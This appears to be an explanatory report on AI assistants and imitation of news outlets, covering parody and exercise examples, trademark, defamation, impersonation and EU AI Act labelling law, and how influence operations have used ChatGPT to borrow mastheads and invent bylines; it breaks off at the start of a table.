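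This test was small and didn't include news pages, but it suggests that a detector could pass a spoofed BBC page as genuine or flag a genuine one as fake. The second error helps people who want to dismiss real reporting. After the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to refute rumours of his death, social media users claimed he was dead, citing Hive's estimate of a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated as proof. Comparisons with other footage from the café confirmed that the video was authentic.

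An assistant can add a provenance mark to every image with no downside, whatever else it changes. But the visible name and words matter more for people who might be deceived by a forwarded screenshot.

### Requests B and C with the changes made

For request B, the assistant could keep the blackletter title and solemn layout but change the paper's name:

> The No Work Times
>
> "All the News That Can Wait Until Tuesday"
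>
> MONDAY, CANCELLED
>
> MAYOR BANS MONDAYS
>
> Sunday Extended by 24 Hours; Residents Told to Surrender Alarm Clocks
>
> By Sonny Day

Readers would still recognise the newspaper, and the altered name would show that the piece is a parody without interrupting the joke. If the user insisted on the exact masthead, the assistant could use it and add a small "PARODY" beside the date, because the headline already makes deception unlikely.

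The headline "Mayor resigns" would need a firmer approach, since restoring the real name would produce a believable hoax. The assistant could keep the invented name and add something impossible to the headline, such as "Mayor Resigns to Spend More Time With Potholes". This would change the joke, and a user who wanted the original would be right to feel the loss.

For request C, the assistant could put the label in the broadcaster's name as well as around the script:

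> EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE
>
> This is the Exercise News Network. We're getting reports that the dam above the town has failed. County officials have told people in the lower valley to move to higher ground now. We've also heard that the main bridge is closed, but we haven't been able to confirm that. Our correspondent is on the way to the emergency shelter.
>
> This bulletin is part of a county flood exercise. No dam has failed.
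>
> EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE

The unconfirmed report about the bridge gives participants something to check, as the early reports from San Juan do in FEMA's script. The planner can add the name of the dam and the date of the drill. A hoaxer could delete the warnings and type "BBC" in a few seconds, but would then have only a few sentences of plain text.

A finished clip would need more protection. The assistant should keep "EXERCISE" and the date on screen in every frame, placed where cropping them out would spoil the picture. In an audio version, the presenter should repeat the warning during the report, so that a short extract is likely to include it.

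If the planner objects that nobody will react naturally to an invented network, the county can tell participants at the start to treat the network's bulletins as they would the BBC's. The exercise still won't show whether they would trust the BBC in a real flood.

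## What trademark, impersonation and transparency law forbids

A county that wanted to test people's trust in the BBC itself would first have to find out whether it may use the BBC's name. No single law covers the imitation of news outlets. Trademark law deals with mastheads, publicity and defamation law deal with bylines, and fraud law depends on what the imitator is trying to gain. Since August 2026, the European Union has also required marks or labels on some AI-made content. These laws rest on different principles, so there is some legal support for both the permission view and the purpose view.

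### House style

Copyright protects the particular words or images in which someone expresses an idea, but not the idea or a general manner of expressing it. The Economist owns its articles, but not dry humor or British spelling. Request A is therefore lawful as long as the assistant doesn't copy sentences from the magazine.

Pictures are riskier to imitate. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), the artist Saul Steinberg sued over a film poster that resembled his New Yorker cover of the world as seen from Ninth Avenue. A federal judge in New York ruled for him. Columbia was free to use the idea of a city-dweller's shrunken view of the world, but its poster had also copied the look of particular buildings and the lettering. The judge called style "one ingredient" of expression. An assistant can safely imitate The New Yorker's covers in general, but it could infringe copyright by copying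 one of them too closely.

### The American test for confusion

The main American trademark statute, the Lanham Act, forbids commercial uses of a mark that are likely to confuse people about who made, sponsored or approved a product. Federal courts in New York weigh eight factors from a 1961 case about the Polaroid name:

- how strong the mark is
- how similar the imitation is
- how closely the two products compete
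- whether the owner might enter the imitator's market
- whether anyone has actually been confused
- whether the imitator acted in good faith
- how good the imitator's product is
- how careful its buyers are

Judges don't add these up like points. They ask whether an appreciable number of ordinary buyers would probably make the mistake.

The owner of a famous mark can also sue for dilution without showing that anyone was confused. Dilution means making a mark less distinctive or harming its reputation, for example by associating it with something disgusting. Congress exempted noncommercial uses and parodies that don't use the mark as a brand for the parodist's own goods.

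Courts have applied trademark law less strictly to artistic works. In *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), the film star Ginger Rogers sued over Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, about two cabaret dancers who imitate her and Fred Astaire. The federal appeals court in New York ruled for the film-makers. It held that the title of an artistic work doesn't break trademark law unless it has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content.

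The same court applied this reasoning to a copied cover in *Cliffs Notes v. Bantam Doubleday Dell* (1989). The humour magazine Spy had produced *Spy Notes*, which mocked fashionable novels in the format of the Cliffs Notes study guides. Its cover imitated the guides' yellow and black design but also carried the words "A Satire". The appeals court lifted a lower court's ban on the book. It explained that a parody must convey "that it is the original, but also that it is not the original". One that conveys only the first message is a poor parody and open to a trademark claim, because it will confuse customers.

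The Onion made a similar point about readers who first believe a parody and then notice the joke. The court required something that lets readers notice the joke, though it didn't have to be a label.

### Parodies for sale

In *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), the Supreme Court narrowed the protection that courts had built on *Rogers*. VIP sold Bad Spaniels, a dog toy that parodied a Jack Daniel's bottle. The justices ruled unanimously that *Rogers* doesn't apply when someone uses another company's mark as a brand for their own goods. In those cases, courts still consider the parody, but only as one reason buyers might not be confused.

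The case then went back to the trial judge, who decided in January 2025 that buyers were unlikely to be confused but that the toy damaged the whiskey's reputation. A parodist can therefore lose on dilution even when a court finds confusion unlikely.

In December 2023, the appeals court in New York applied the Supreme Court's ruling to a warped version of a Vans sneaker. It upheld an order against the art collective MSCHF, which had described the shoe as a comment on sneaker culture.

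If the user in request B posts the front page for free, these rulings probably don't matter. The Times's masthead is a strong trademark and the copy would be nearly exact, but the ban on Mondays tells readers the page is a parody, the second message that *Cliffs Notes* requires, and the use is noncommercial. Printing the page on mugs for sale is riskier. A masthead shows who publishes a newspaper, so a court might treat it as the mug's brand. The parodist could answer that the masthead is part of the joke and that the mug company sells under its own name. If the headline were "Mayor resigns," readers might not get that second message.

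For request D, nearly every relevant factor favours the BBC because the imitator wants to confuse people. But trademark law mainly covers the use of marks in trade. A fraudster who uses the page to steer customers towards a fake "safe account" is arguably using the BBC's name to promote a service. Someone who posts it just to cause a panic is harder to sue under the Lanham Act, even though the bank might suffer the same damage.

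The appeals court in Washington, D.C., emphasised this limit in *Farah v. Esquire* (2013). Esquire's website had published a mock news item about Joseph Farah, who ran the conservative site WorldNetDaily. It claimed that he was pulping a book, released the day before, that questioned where Barack Obama was born. Some readers believed it, and about 90 minutes later Esquire added a note saying it was satire. The court dismissed Farah's trademark-law claim because the item wasn't commercial speech.

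It also dismissed his defamation claim. The court considered how a reasonable reader would understand the piece after time to reflect, even if some real readers were fooled. That test works well for political satire, but a bank's customers who think they are about to lose their savings may not stop to reflect.

### Passing off in Britain and a fake newspaper in Canada

In Britain, an outlet can sue for passing off, a claim that judges developed before trademark statutes existed. The outlet must show that it has goodwill among the public, that the imitator misrepresented something as the outlet's work or as connected with it, and that this caused or is likely to cause damage. The BBC could easily prove goodwill. For request D, it could probably prove the other two elements as well, although the rule is again aimed at traders.

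British courts have been less tolerant than American ones of parody that some readers mistake for the real thing. In the 1990s, London's Evening Standard ran a spoof diary of the politician Alan Clark, who was famous for his published diaries. Clark's photograph and a headline calling it his secret diary appeared above the text, and an introduction named the journalist Peter Bradshaw as the writer. Clark won in *Clark v. Associated Newspapers* (1998) because the judge found that a substantial number of readers would still think Clark had written it. The headline and photograph outweighed the introduction. An assistant that puts a small "parody" line under a large BBC logo could have the same problem.

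A Canadian case is much closer to request B. In June 2007, activists in Vancouver handed out an imitation of The Vancouver Sun that mocked what they saw as the paper's pro-Israel coverage. Its lead story, "Study Shows Truth Biased Against Israel", had the byline "Cyn Sorsheep". The Sun's owner, Canwest, sued several people and the printer. In *Canwest v. Horizon* (2008), a court official in British Columbia struck out parts of one defendant's defence and held that parody was no answer to a claim of copyright infringement. The ruling covered only what the defendant could argue and was not a final judgment on the imitation.

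In 2012, Parliament added parody and satire to the purposes for which copying can be lawful "fair dealing" under copyright law. The copying must still be fair, and Parliament added no matching exception to trademark law.

In *United Airlines v. Cooperstock* (2017), United sued Jeremy Cooperstock, a Montreal professor whose complaints site, Untied.com, closely resembled the airline's own. The Federal Court accepted that the site was a parody for copyright purposes but found the copying unfair, and also ruled for United on trademarks and passing off. Someone who handed out a fake Vancouver Sun today would have a copyright argument that the activists of 2007 lacked, but would still face the trademark claim.

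### What a journalist can claim

In the United States, the right of publicity is the basis of Julia Angwin's main claims against Grammarly's owner. New York's version covers only advertising and trade, so it gives journalists little help against someone who posts a free screenshot of a fake article with their name on it.

Defamation law fits request D more closely. The correspondent would have to prove that the page made a false statement of fact that harmed her reputation. If she is well known, she must also show that whoever published the page knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was false, which is easy to prove against someone who invented the story.

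A false byline can be defamatory even when the article never mentions the journalist. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a case about quotations that the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson said a journalist had made up, the Supreme Court explained that an invented quotation can harm the person named by attributing a false claim to them, or by making them look bad for having said such a thing. A false report about a bank under a correspondent's byline makes the correspondent look careless or dishonest as soon as the truth comes out. The bank has a simpler claim, since the page falsely says that it has stopped paying customers.

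The law strongly protects parodies of famous people. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court threw out damages that the preacher Jerry Falwell had won over a fake advertisement in which he recalled having sex with his mother in an outhouse. The page had a small disclaimer at the bottom, and the jury had already found that nobody could reasonably take the ad as fact.

British law comes closer to the permission view. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person has the right not to be falsely named as the author of a written work, and needn't prove damage to their reputation. The right lasts until 20 years after their death. Clark won on this ground as well as for passing off. Publishing a fake column under a British journalist's name could therefore break the law even if the column is flattering, although an American court might allow it.

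### Rules against impersonation and fraud

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, adopted a rule against impersonation in 2024. Mondaq's *FTC's New Impersonation Rule Takes Effect Today* explains that the rule forbids falsely posing as a business or claiming a business's sponsorship, and allows the FTC to seek civil penalties. The rule counts nonprofits as businesses, so it should protect most outlets. It applies only to misrepresentations that matter to people's decisions and affect commerce. It would therefore cover Request D if a fraudster made it, but not the front page about Mondays.

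The rule protects businesses and government bodies, so it covers the BBC's name but not the correspondent's. The FTC's March proposal, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), would have added individuals. It would also have made toolmakers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use their products for unlawful impersonation. The FTC's announcement gave the example of an AI platform that creates images, video or text.

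The FTC had already left a toolmaker provision out of the original rule, saying that it "warrants further analysis", according to Legal Dive. In December 2024 it decided not to proceed with the new version either (FTC, 2024). The provision's "reason to know" standard would have been demanding for an assistant's developer, which has reason to know that some users are fraudsters but usually can't tell which ones.

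The FTC has been similarly cautious in using its general powers. In 2024 it accused Rytr, a writing assistant, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews, and obtained an order against the company, but it set that order aside in December 2025.

A person who uses request D to steal money commits wire fraud under US federal law, regardless of which tool made the page. British law also covers some hoaxers who don't want money. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to send, without a reasonable excuse, a message the sender knows is false and intends to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. Someone who posts a fake BBC bulletin about a dam failure to terrify a town could be guilty, but the county planner, who warns participants that the bulletin is an exercise, would not be.

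Notebookcheck, covering CORRECTIV's test of four assistants, quotes the German media lawyer Christian Solmecke as saying that convincing AI-made news posts can amount to forged electronic documents. Depending on the content, they can also be defamation, slander or incitement. Niklas Mühleis, a German IT and AI lawyer, adds that the imitated outlet can demand an injunction and damages. Trademark law also bars unauthorised commercial use of logos such as that of Tagesschau, the main German television news programme, but Solmecke says the ban usually doesn't apply to private sharing.

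The forgery argument is the least certain of these. The German offence covers data that would be a forged document on paper, and it requires intent to deceive someone in legal dealings. A fake bank statement easily fits this definition. A news post rarely proves a legal right or duty, though a page meant to make customers move their money comes closer than a hoax about the chancellor. The slander provision suits request D better because it expressly covers knowingly false claims that could endanger someone's credit.

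### Marks and labels under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure but doesn't prohibit imitation. It divides the disclosure duties between providers (the companies that put an AI system on the market) and deployers (the people or organisations that use one professionally).

Providers such as OpenAI must ensure that AI-made text, images, audio and video contain a machine-readable mark. Deployers must tell their audience when they show a deepfake, or when they publish AI-written text to inform people about a matter of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these duties with examples, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the duties mean.

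Private individuals don't have the deployer's duty. The Commission's examples of exempt use include deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. Someone can therefore post a fake BBC clip as a prank without breaching this part of the Act, although the provider must still have marked it. Anyone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional, so people who regularly make money from fraudulent fakes must, in theory, label them.

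The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. One of the Commission's examples is an invented discussion of the news that uses the cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's presenters.

A screenshot of a BBC page is harder to classify. The Commission interprets "entities" as animals and other living things, so the BBC isn't one. It interprets "objects" as material items, which fits a printed front page better than a web page. A realistic photograph of queues outside the bank would make the screenshot more clearly a deepfake, because the photograph would show an event.

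Whether content counts as a deepfake depends on the audience's expectations, regardless of the deployer's intentions. People taking part in the flood exercise know that the dam is intact, so a realistic clip made for them may not be a deepfake. Deployers must consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see it, including children and people who know little about AI, but not everyone to whom a stranger might forward it. The bank's security trainer, by contrast, is acting professionally and wants the staff to believe the page. If the page counts as a deepfake, Article 50 requires a label that would ruin the test.

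A deployer must still disclose a deepfake that is part of an evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. This is less demanding than the notice requirement that a judge rejected in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. Exaggeration, publication on a comedy site and an audience that expects jokes all help a work qualify for the lighter duty, but content that could confuse people needs the ordinary label. If a work is both informative and creative, the Commission treats it as informative. A comedy site's page about Mondays should qualify, but one headlined "Mayor resigns" probably wouldn't.

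The lighter duty doesn't cover text, but publishers can leave AI-written text unlabelled if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include fact-checking, and the Commission wants the responsible person's or organisation's contact details to be easy to find. A columnist who checks the water-prices essay and publishes it under her own name would meet these conditions. They make less sense for a parody, because its claims, such as a ban on Mondays, are deliberately false. A parodist would do better to argue that the text wasn't meant to inform the public.

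A deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without special software. The disclosure must also be there when they first see or hear the content. A notice at the beginning isn't enough if viewers are likely to join partway through, which favours FEMA's running ticker over a single opening title.

Article 50 requires the deployer to disclose that AI made the content, not that the content is false. The county can label its clip "EXERCISE: no dam has failed" to avoid frightening viewers, but if the clip counts as a deepfake, the county must also disclose that AI made it.

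These duties took effect on August 2, 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that providers of generative systems already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks, an extension that has now ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the Commission says the lower of the two applies to small and medium-sized companies.

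CORRECTIV's test took place near the start of the extension. Notebookcheck mentions the new rules alongside the finding that only one provider put a visible label on its images. But Article 50 makes the deployer responsible for the visible label, so an assistant's unlabelled output doesn't by itself show that the provider broke the law.

Companies can use a code of practice to comply with the EU AI Act's transparency obligations. The European Commission announced the final version on June 10 and describes it as voluntary (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts wrote the code (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed "AI-generated" icons (Orrick, *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)*,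 2026).

If the Commission finds a code adequate, regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow it, and may reduce the fines of those that do. Companies that don't sign should expect more requests for information and have to show that their own methods work. Following the code or labelling an imitation doesn't make it lawful in other respects, so the outlet can still sue over its trademark, and the correspondent over the use of her voice.

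### Whether the user or the provider is liable

The user is the obvious defendant in all these cases, because they ask for the page and decide where to send it. Outlets may still prefer to sue the provider, which is easier to find and can afford to pay.

American trademark law makes a supplier liable if it encourages infringement or keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the appeals court in New York held that eBay could be liable only if it knew about particular listings of counterfeit jewellery, not just that counterfeits were being sold on its site.

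A developer could also argue that it knows only in general terms that people use its assistant to make fake news pages, but the assistant processes every request. If someone types "make this look like the BBC so customers believe it", a court would have to decide whether the developer knows what its model has processed. If the court decides that it does, the general-knowledge defence becomes much weaker.

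An outlet could also argue that the provider itself is using the mark. The New York Times does so in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which is mainly about copyright. It alleges that their systems dilute its trademarks by attributing to the Times things it never published. In one of its examples, a model invented a Times article linking orange juice to a type of cancer.

The New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, The Denver Post and other papers made similar claims in 2024. They allege that ChatGPT invented a Chicago Tribune recommendation for an infant lounger that the manufacturer had recalled after babies died. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the dilution claims in the Daily News case, finding that the papers had described a valid claim, which they must still prove. A regional paper must show that the general American public recognises its name, which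 is much easier for the Times.

The publishers in *Dow Jones v. Perplexity*, filed in 2024, allege confusion as well as dilution. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the New York Post accuse the search company Perplexity of presenting invented text as theirs. According to their complaint, one answer copied two paragraphs from a Post article and then added five that the Post had never published. In August 2025, Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case or move it to California. She was deciding where the publishers could sue, so she didn't rule on their trademark argument.

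Another New York judge, Colleen McMahon, did consider that argument in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, in which a group of publishers complained that the AI company Cohere had invented articles under their names. In November 2025, she allowed their trademark claims to proceed.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), a British court found an AI provider liable for trademark infringement. Early versions of Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, sometimes produced pictures with distorted Getty or iStock watermarks. Stability argued that users were responsible because they had written the prompts. The judge disagreed, but found infringement only in a few instances involving old versions.

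These cases differ from request D because none of the users wanted a false attribution. A person who asks Perplexity what the Post reported expects the truth, and Perplexity misleads them. The fraudster who orders a BBC page knows it's fake, and the page deceives only its later readers. The fraudster is therefore more responsible than Perplexity's users, and it is harder to prove that the provider itself "used" the BBC's name. But if the assistant reproduced the BBC's logo on request, the provider can't call that an accident.

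An older doctrine in British law might make the provider liable. In *British Telecommunications v. One in a Million* (1998), two dealers had registered web addresses containing the names of well-known companies. The Court of Appeal ruled against them partly because the addresses were "instruments of fraud", which someone could use to pass themselves off as those companies. A ready-made BBC page with false news is arguably such an instrument, but a plain-text bulletin is not, because the deceiver would still have to build the page.

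Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 has a narrower rule for toolmakers. It covers software whose main purpose is to reproduce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. The rule is therefore more likely to apply to a service built to clone news anchors than to a general-purpose assistant, which has many other uses.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) leave much of the risk with customers. OpenAI promises to cover some intellectual property claims against businesses that use its API or its business versions of ChatGPT, but not trademark claims over a customer's use of output "in trade or commerce". The promise also doesn't apply if the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or ignored a safety feature. A company that sells mugs with the Times's masthead would have to defend itself. The terms only divide liability between OpenAI and its customers, so the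 Times could still sue OpenAI.

The same terms forbid using OpenAI's image and video features to reproduce anyone's likeness without express consent. Unlike the usage policies, they don't limit the ban to likenesses that could confuse people. Read literally, they would require the mayor's consent for a cartoonish portrait beside the headline about Mondays, although American law would almost certainly protect the portrait.

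### Lawful deception and harmless breaches

Some deceptive pages break few laws or none. Suppose someone in Ohio uses an assistant to fake a BBC report that a local bridge will close for a year, and posts it from a personal account. Commuters could make plans based on it. But the person sells nothing, so trademark law and the FTC's rule probably don't apply, and the report makes no claim about anyone's character, so nobody has an obvious defamation claim. EU transparency rules probably don't apply either, even if Europeans see the report, because the person is acting privately. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices rejected the idea that a statement loses constitutional protection just because it is false.

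Other pages are unlawful but do little or no harm. The Commission counts a realistic AI avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees as a deepfake, so a European company would need to label it even if the executive had approved every word. A British charity could break the law by printing an affectionate imitation of a columnist who died ten years ago under the columnist's name alone. The columnist's estate would have a claim even if readers enjoyed the piece and the family did not object.

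## Whether borrowed mastheads deceive, and what AI adds

The fake report about the Ohio bridge matters only if commuters believe it. Researchers disagree about whether the BBC's name makes commuters more likely to believe the story or whether they judge it mainly by how plausible it sounds. Researchers also disagree about how much an assistant helps forgers who already have photo editors and can copy a web page's code.

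### Experiments that change the source

The best evidence that mastheads matter little comes from Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*. They showed 562 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false, formatted like a Facebook feed. Some participants saw no publisher, some saw the publisher's web address in small grey type, and some saw a large banner with the publisher's logo. Showing the publisher made no significant difference to which headlines people believed or were willing to share. A repeat with 1,845 people compared the grey address with the banner and also found no effect.

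To find out why, the researchers asked other people to rate either their trust in the publishers or the accuracy of the headlines with no publisher shown. The two ratings were correlated, at 0.73 for the original headlines (1 would be a perfect match) and at 0.53 and 0.43 in two surveys that used 600 other headlines. Most headlines seemed about as believable as their publishers were trusted, so readers learned little from seeing the publisher's name.

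The outlet's name did affect belief in a final experiment, in which 2,007 people rated 30 headlines with or without the publisher's address. A mainstream outlet's address made implausible headlines more believable but did little for those that people already found plausible. The correlation between a headline's plausibility and the effect of naming the outlet was −0.37.

Forgeries often involve this kind of mismatch, as with the claim about the bank in request D. The Times's masthead might add less to "Mayor resigns" because that headline is already plausible. But the outlets in this study had published the headlines that carried their names, so the results are only weak evidence of how people react to forged headlines.

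Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, came closer to testing a forgery. They showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users messages with true or false news, credited to BBC News or to nobody. The BBC's name made the messages significantly more credible. People's responses to false messages with the BBC's name were statistically indistinguishable from their responses to true ones. The survey may have missed a small difference, but the result suggests that participants weren't good at spotting a false story with the BBC's name on it.

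This was a direct test of a borrowed name in a short message. It didn't cover a counterfeit website with links and older stories, or a clip with a cloned presenter. Those fakes give a forger more ways to look convincing but also more chances to make a mistake, so they could fool more people or fewer.

Vaccari and colleagues also describe two earlier WhatsApp experiments. In Colombia and Mexico, people found false stories more credible and were more willing to read and share them when the stories came with a link to the outlet that had published them. In Hong Kong, naming a pro-opposition outlet made no difference across the whole sample and changed opinions only among people on the other side of the dispute.

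A masthead therefore helps a forger mainly with people who trust it. *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* (Traberg, Harjani and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion after five experiments with 20,477 participants in all. Sources that shared a person's politics made misleading headlines more believable, but only if the sources also seemed credible. Showing a source from the other side made no difference compared with showing none.

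Some of the harm doesn't depend on trust. Baum and Abdel Rahman (2020), in *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*, had people read headlines about strangers on the websites of well-known German media. Negative headlines made readers think worse of the strangers whether or not they trusted the outlet. A page that customers half suspect could harm the bank in request D in the same way. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports experiments in which statements seemed truer when they came from reliable news sources, but also when people had seen them before, whoever had made them.

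In all of these studies, researchers asked people to judge what they saw. Someone scrolling on a phone may not judge anything, and may notice a logo before the claim.

### Views, belief and money

Outside the laboratory, people usually measure a fake by its views. A view means that a post appeared on a screen, so the total can include people who scrolled past, fact-checkers and automated accounts. OpenAI has used the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, to rate how far a campaign spreads. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), a campaign at level 1 stays within one community or platform, and one at level 6 provokes a policy response or another concrete action, such as violence. None of the five campaigns OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above 2.

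Even a very large audience doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites an estimate that posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency reached 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 American election. Gregory Eady and colleagues later compared Americans' exposure to Russian accounts on Twitter with their survey answers during that campaign and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, warned in Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* (2024) that there is "a big difference" between posting online and reaching an audience.

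### Cloned sites, fake clips and invented papers

Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that began in 2022, copied whole news websites. The research group EU DisinfoLab found clones of at least 17 outlets, including Bild, Der Spiegel and The Guardian, at addresses that closely resembled the real ones. A reader who clicked on a Facebook advertisement would see what looked like a Spiegel article. In September 2022, Meta removed more than 1,600 Facebook accounts linked to the campaign, which had spent about $105,000 on advertisements. Only about 4,000 accounts followed its Facebook pages, but advertisements also reach people who don't follow a page. The US government seized 32 of the campaign's web addresses in 2024.

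Doppelganger evidently didn't need an AI assistant to copy mastheads, since its original forgeries appeared months before ChatGPT and show no sign of AI use. OpenAI later caught Doppelganger and other groups using its tools. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* describes most of that work as simple, such as writing comments, translating articles and correcting grammar.

Storm-1679, Microsoft's name for another pro-Russian group, makes short videos with the logos of real broadcasters and newspapers. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) mentions a pro-Russian group that experimented with AI while imitating ABC and Politico. The research organisations CheckFirst and Reset Tech, which call Storm-1679's campaign Operation Overload, counted 230 pieces of content in the year to June 2024 and 587 in a later period of about eight months. The campaign's monthly output had almost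 quadrupled, and the researchers found that AI tools had helped to make most of the newer material. Some clips put cloned voices over footage of real people.

Most of these clips attracted little attention from genuine users. One exception, in February 2025, carried the logo of the entertainment channel E! News and claimed that the American aid agency USAID had paid film stars to visit Ukraine. It drew millions of views after Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. shared it. Those views depended much more on the two men's followings than on how well the clip was made.

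Storm-1516, a third Russian operation, mostly invents local newspapers rather than imitating existing outlets. Their names include DC Weekly and the Chicago Chronicle, which was also the name of a real paper that closed in 1907. NewsGuard had counted 167 such sites by June 2024. The group also invented a San Francisco television station and used it to spread a video in which an actor falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured a girl in a hit-and-run. Microsoft reported that this video and another from the group drew millions of views.

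DC Weekly's best-known story was that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. Repeating a claim is better evidence of belief than seeing it, though some politicians may have found the story useful without believing it.

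Domestic political actors, as well as foreign governments, forge news headlines. Vaccari and colleagues mention an American campaign for governor that ran Facebook ads showing a newspaper headline that campaign staff had altered. In August 2024, during riots in Britain, a leader of the far-right party Britain First posted a fake Daily Telegraph headline under the name of one of the paper's reporters, and Musk amplified it. Both forgeries required only basic editing.

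### Investment scams and false interviews

Fraudsters disguise investment offers as news. A typical page uses the layout of the BBC or CNN for an invented interview in which a celebrity or a central banker praises a trading platform. People who leave a phone number get calls from someone posing as a financial adviser. In 2025 the security company CTM360 reported more than 17,000 such pages. Fraudsters use AI to make some of the accompanying videos, in which a cloned presenter introduces a cloned celebrity, but they often build the pages from templates.

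Fraud leaves better evidence of belief than propaganda does, because victims pay. In 2025, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project and its partners examined leaked records from a call centre in Georgia, which show that the centre took about $35 million from more than 6,000 people. Its operators found many of them through online advertisements, some with faked celebrity endorsements. Callers then spent weeks persuading them, so a fake news page might have convinced victims only to give their phone numbers.

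Hackers, by contrast, borrow bylines to steal passwords. In 2019, Erfan Kasraie, an Iranian-born academic in Germany, received an interview request that appeared to come from The Wall Street Journal and used the name of Farnaz Fassihi, a well-known reporter. A later message asked him to enter his Google password to see the questions. Reuters reported that the first email had already made him suspicious because it read more like a fan letter. In 2024, the security company Mandiant described Iranian hackers who posed as staff of The Washington Post and The Economist. Such operations may contact only a few dozen people, and can succeed with a single stolen password.

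An assistant could have turned that fan letter into a normal interview request. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a group linked to China that posed as journalists and analysts to gather intelligence, using ChatGPT to write posts and biographies. This kind of forger never asks for a news page, and the only false thing in the email may be the sender's name.

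### Seven journalists who didn't exist

The Iranian operation that placed articles in real media used a simpler disguise. OpenAI exposed it on October 8 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* and named it "Bogus Bylines". According to Wannenmacher, the operators, who wrote mostly in Persian, gave ChatGPT an English draft and a publication's rules for contributors, then asked whether the draft fitted the rules and how to improve it. Once they had approved the changes, they had ChatGPT write the covering email to the editor.

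Most of the seven authors were supposedly American. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) recounts that one of them, Ervin B. Hoskins, had a column in a small Florida newspaper. His Instagram account was based in Iran, according to Instagram data reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the authors. Hoskins also posted on the American site Daily Kos, but those posts fooled no editor because they ran in a section where anyone can publish without review.

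The total of nearly 100 includes republished copies, and Wannenmacher adds that the figure doesn't mean every article contained a falsehood. The first appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, and more appeared after war broke out between the United States and Iran. One of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers, but nobody knows how many of them read the articles or were persuaded.

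Still, placing articles in established media seems to have worked better than running fake news sites or fake social media accounts. In 2024, an earlier Iranian group used ChatGPT to fill websites that posed as American news outlets, of which The Decoder counted five. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) reported no sign that this material had reached a meaningful audience. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that in the October 2026 investigation, which also covered Russian operations, OpenAI found that campaigns to get stories into established media seemed to reach more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts.

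A ban on using real bylines or mastheads would not have caught Bogus Bylines, because the journalists' names belonged to nobody and the outlets published the articles on their own pages. The editors had given permission, though on false information. An honest freelance writer who isn't fluent in English might also ask an assistant to check a draft against a magazine's rules and write the covering email. The fraud was easier to see across many conversations, in which the same people were writing as several different journalists.

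The International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that OpenAI linked to Russia, borrowed real reputations. Fortune (2026) reports that it promoted misattributed academic research and claimed notable figures as contributors. But the banned accounts had used ChatGPT to write social media posts about the institute, which an assistant could have done without breaking a strict rule on bylines.

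People outside government invent reporters too. In August 2025, Press Gazette reported that Wired and Business Insider had removed articles by a freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard, who apparently didn't exist. An editor had become suspicious when Blanchard pitched a story about a nonexistent Colorado town.

The table shows which of these operations a simple ban could have affected, assuming the operators had asked an assistant to make the disguise.

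| Operation | What it borrowed | Would a ban on real mastheads apply? | Would a ban on real bylines apply? |
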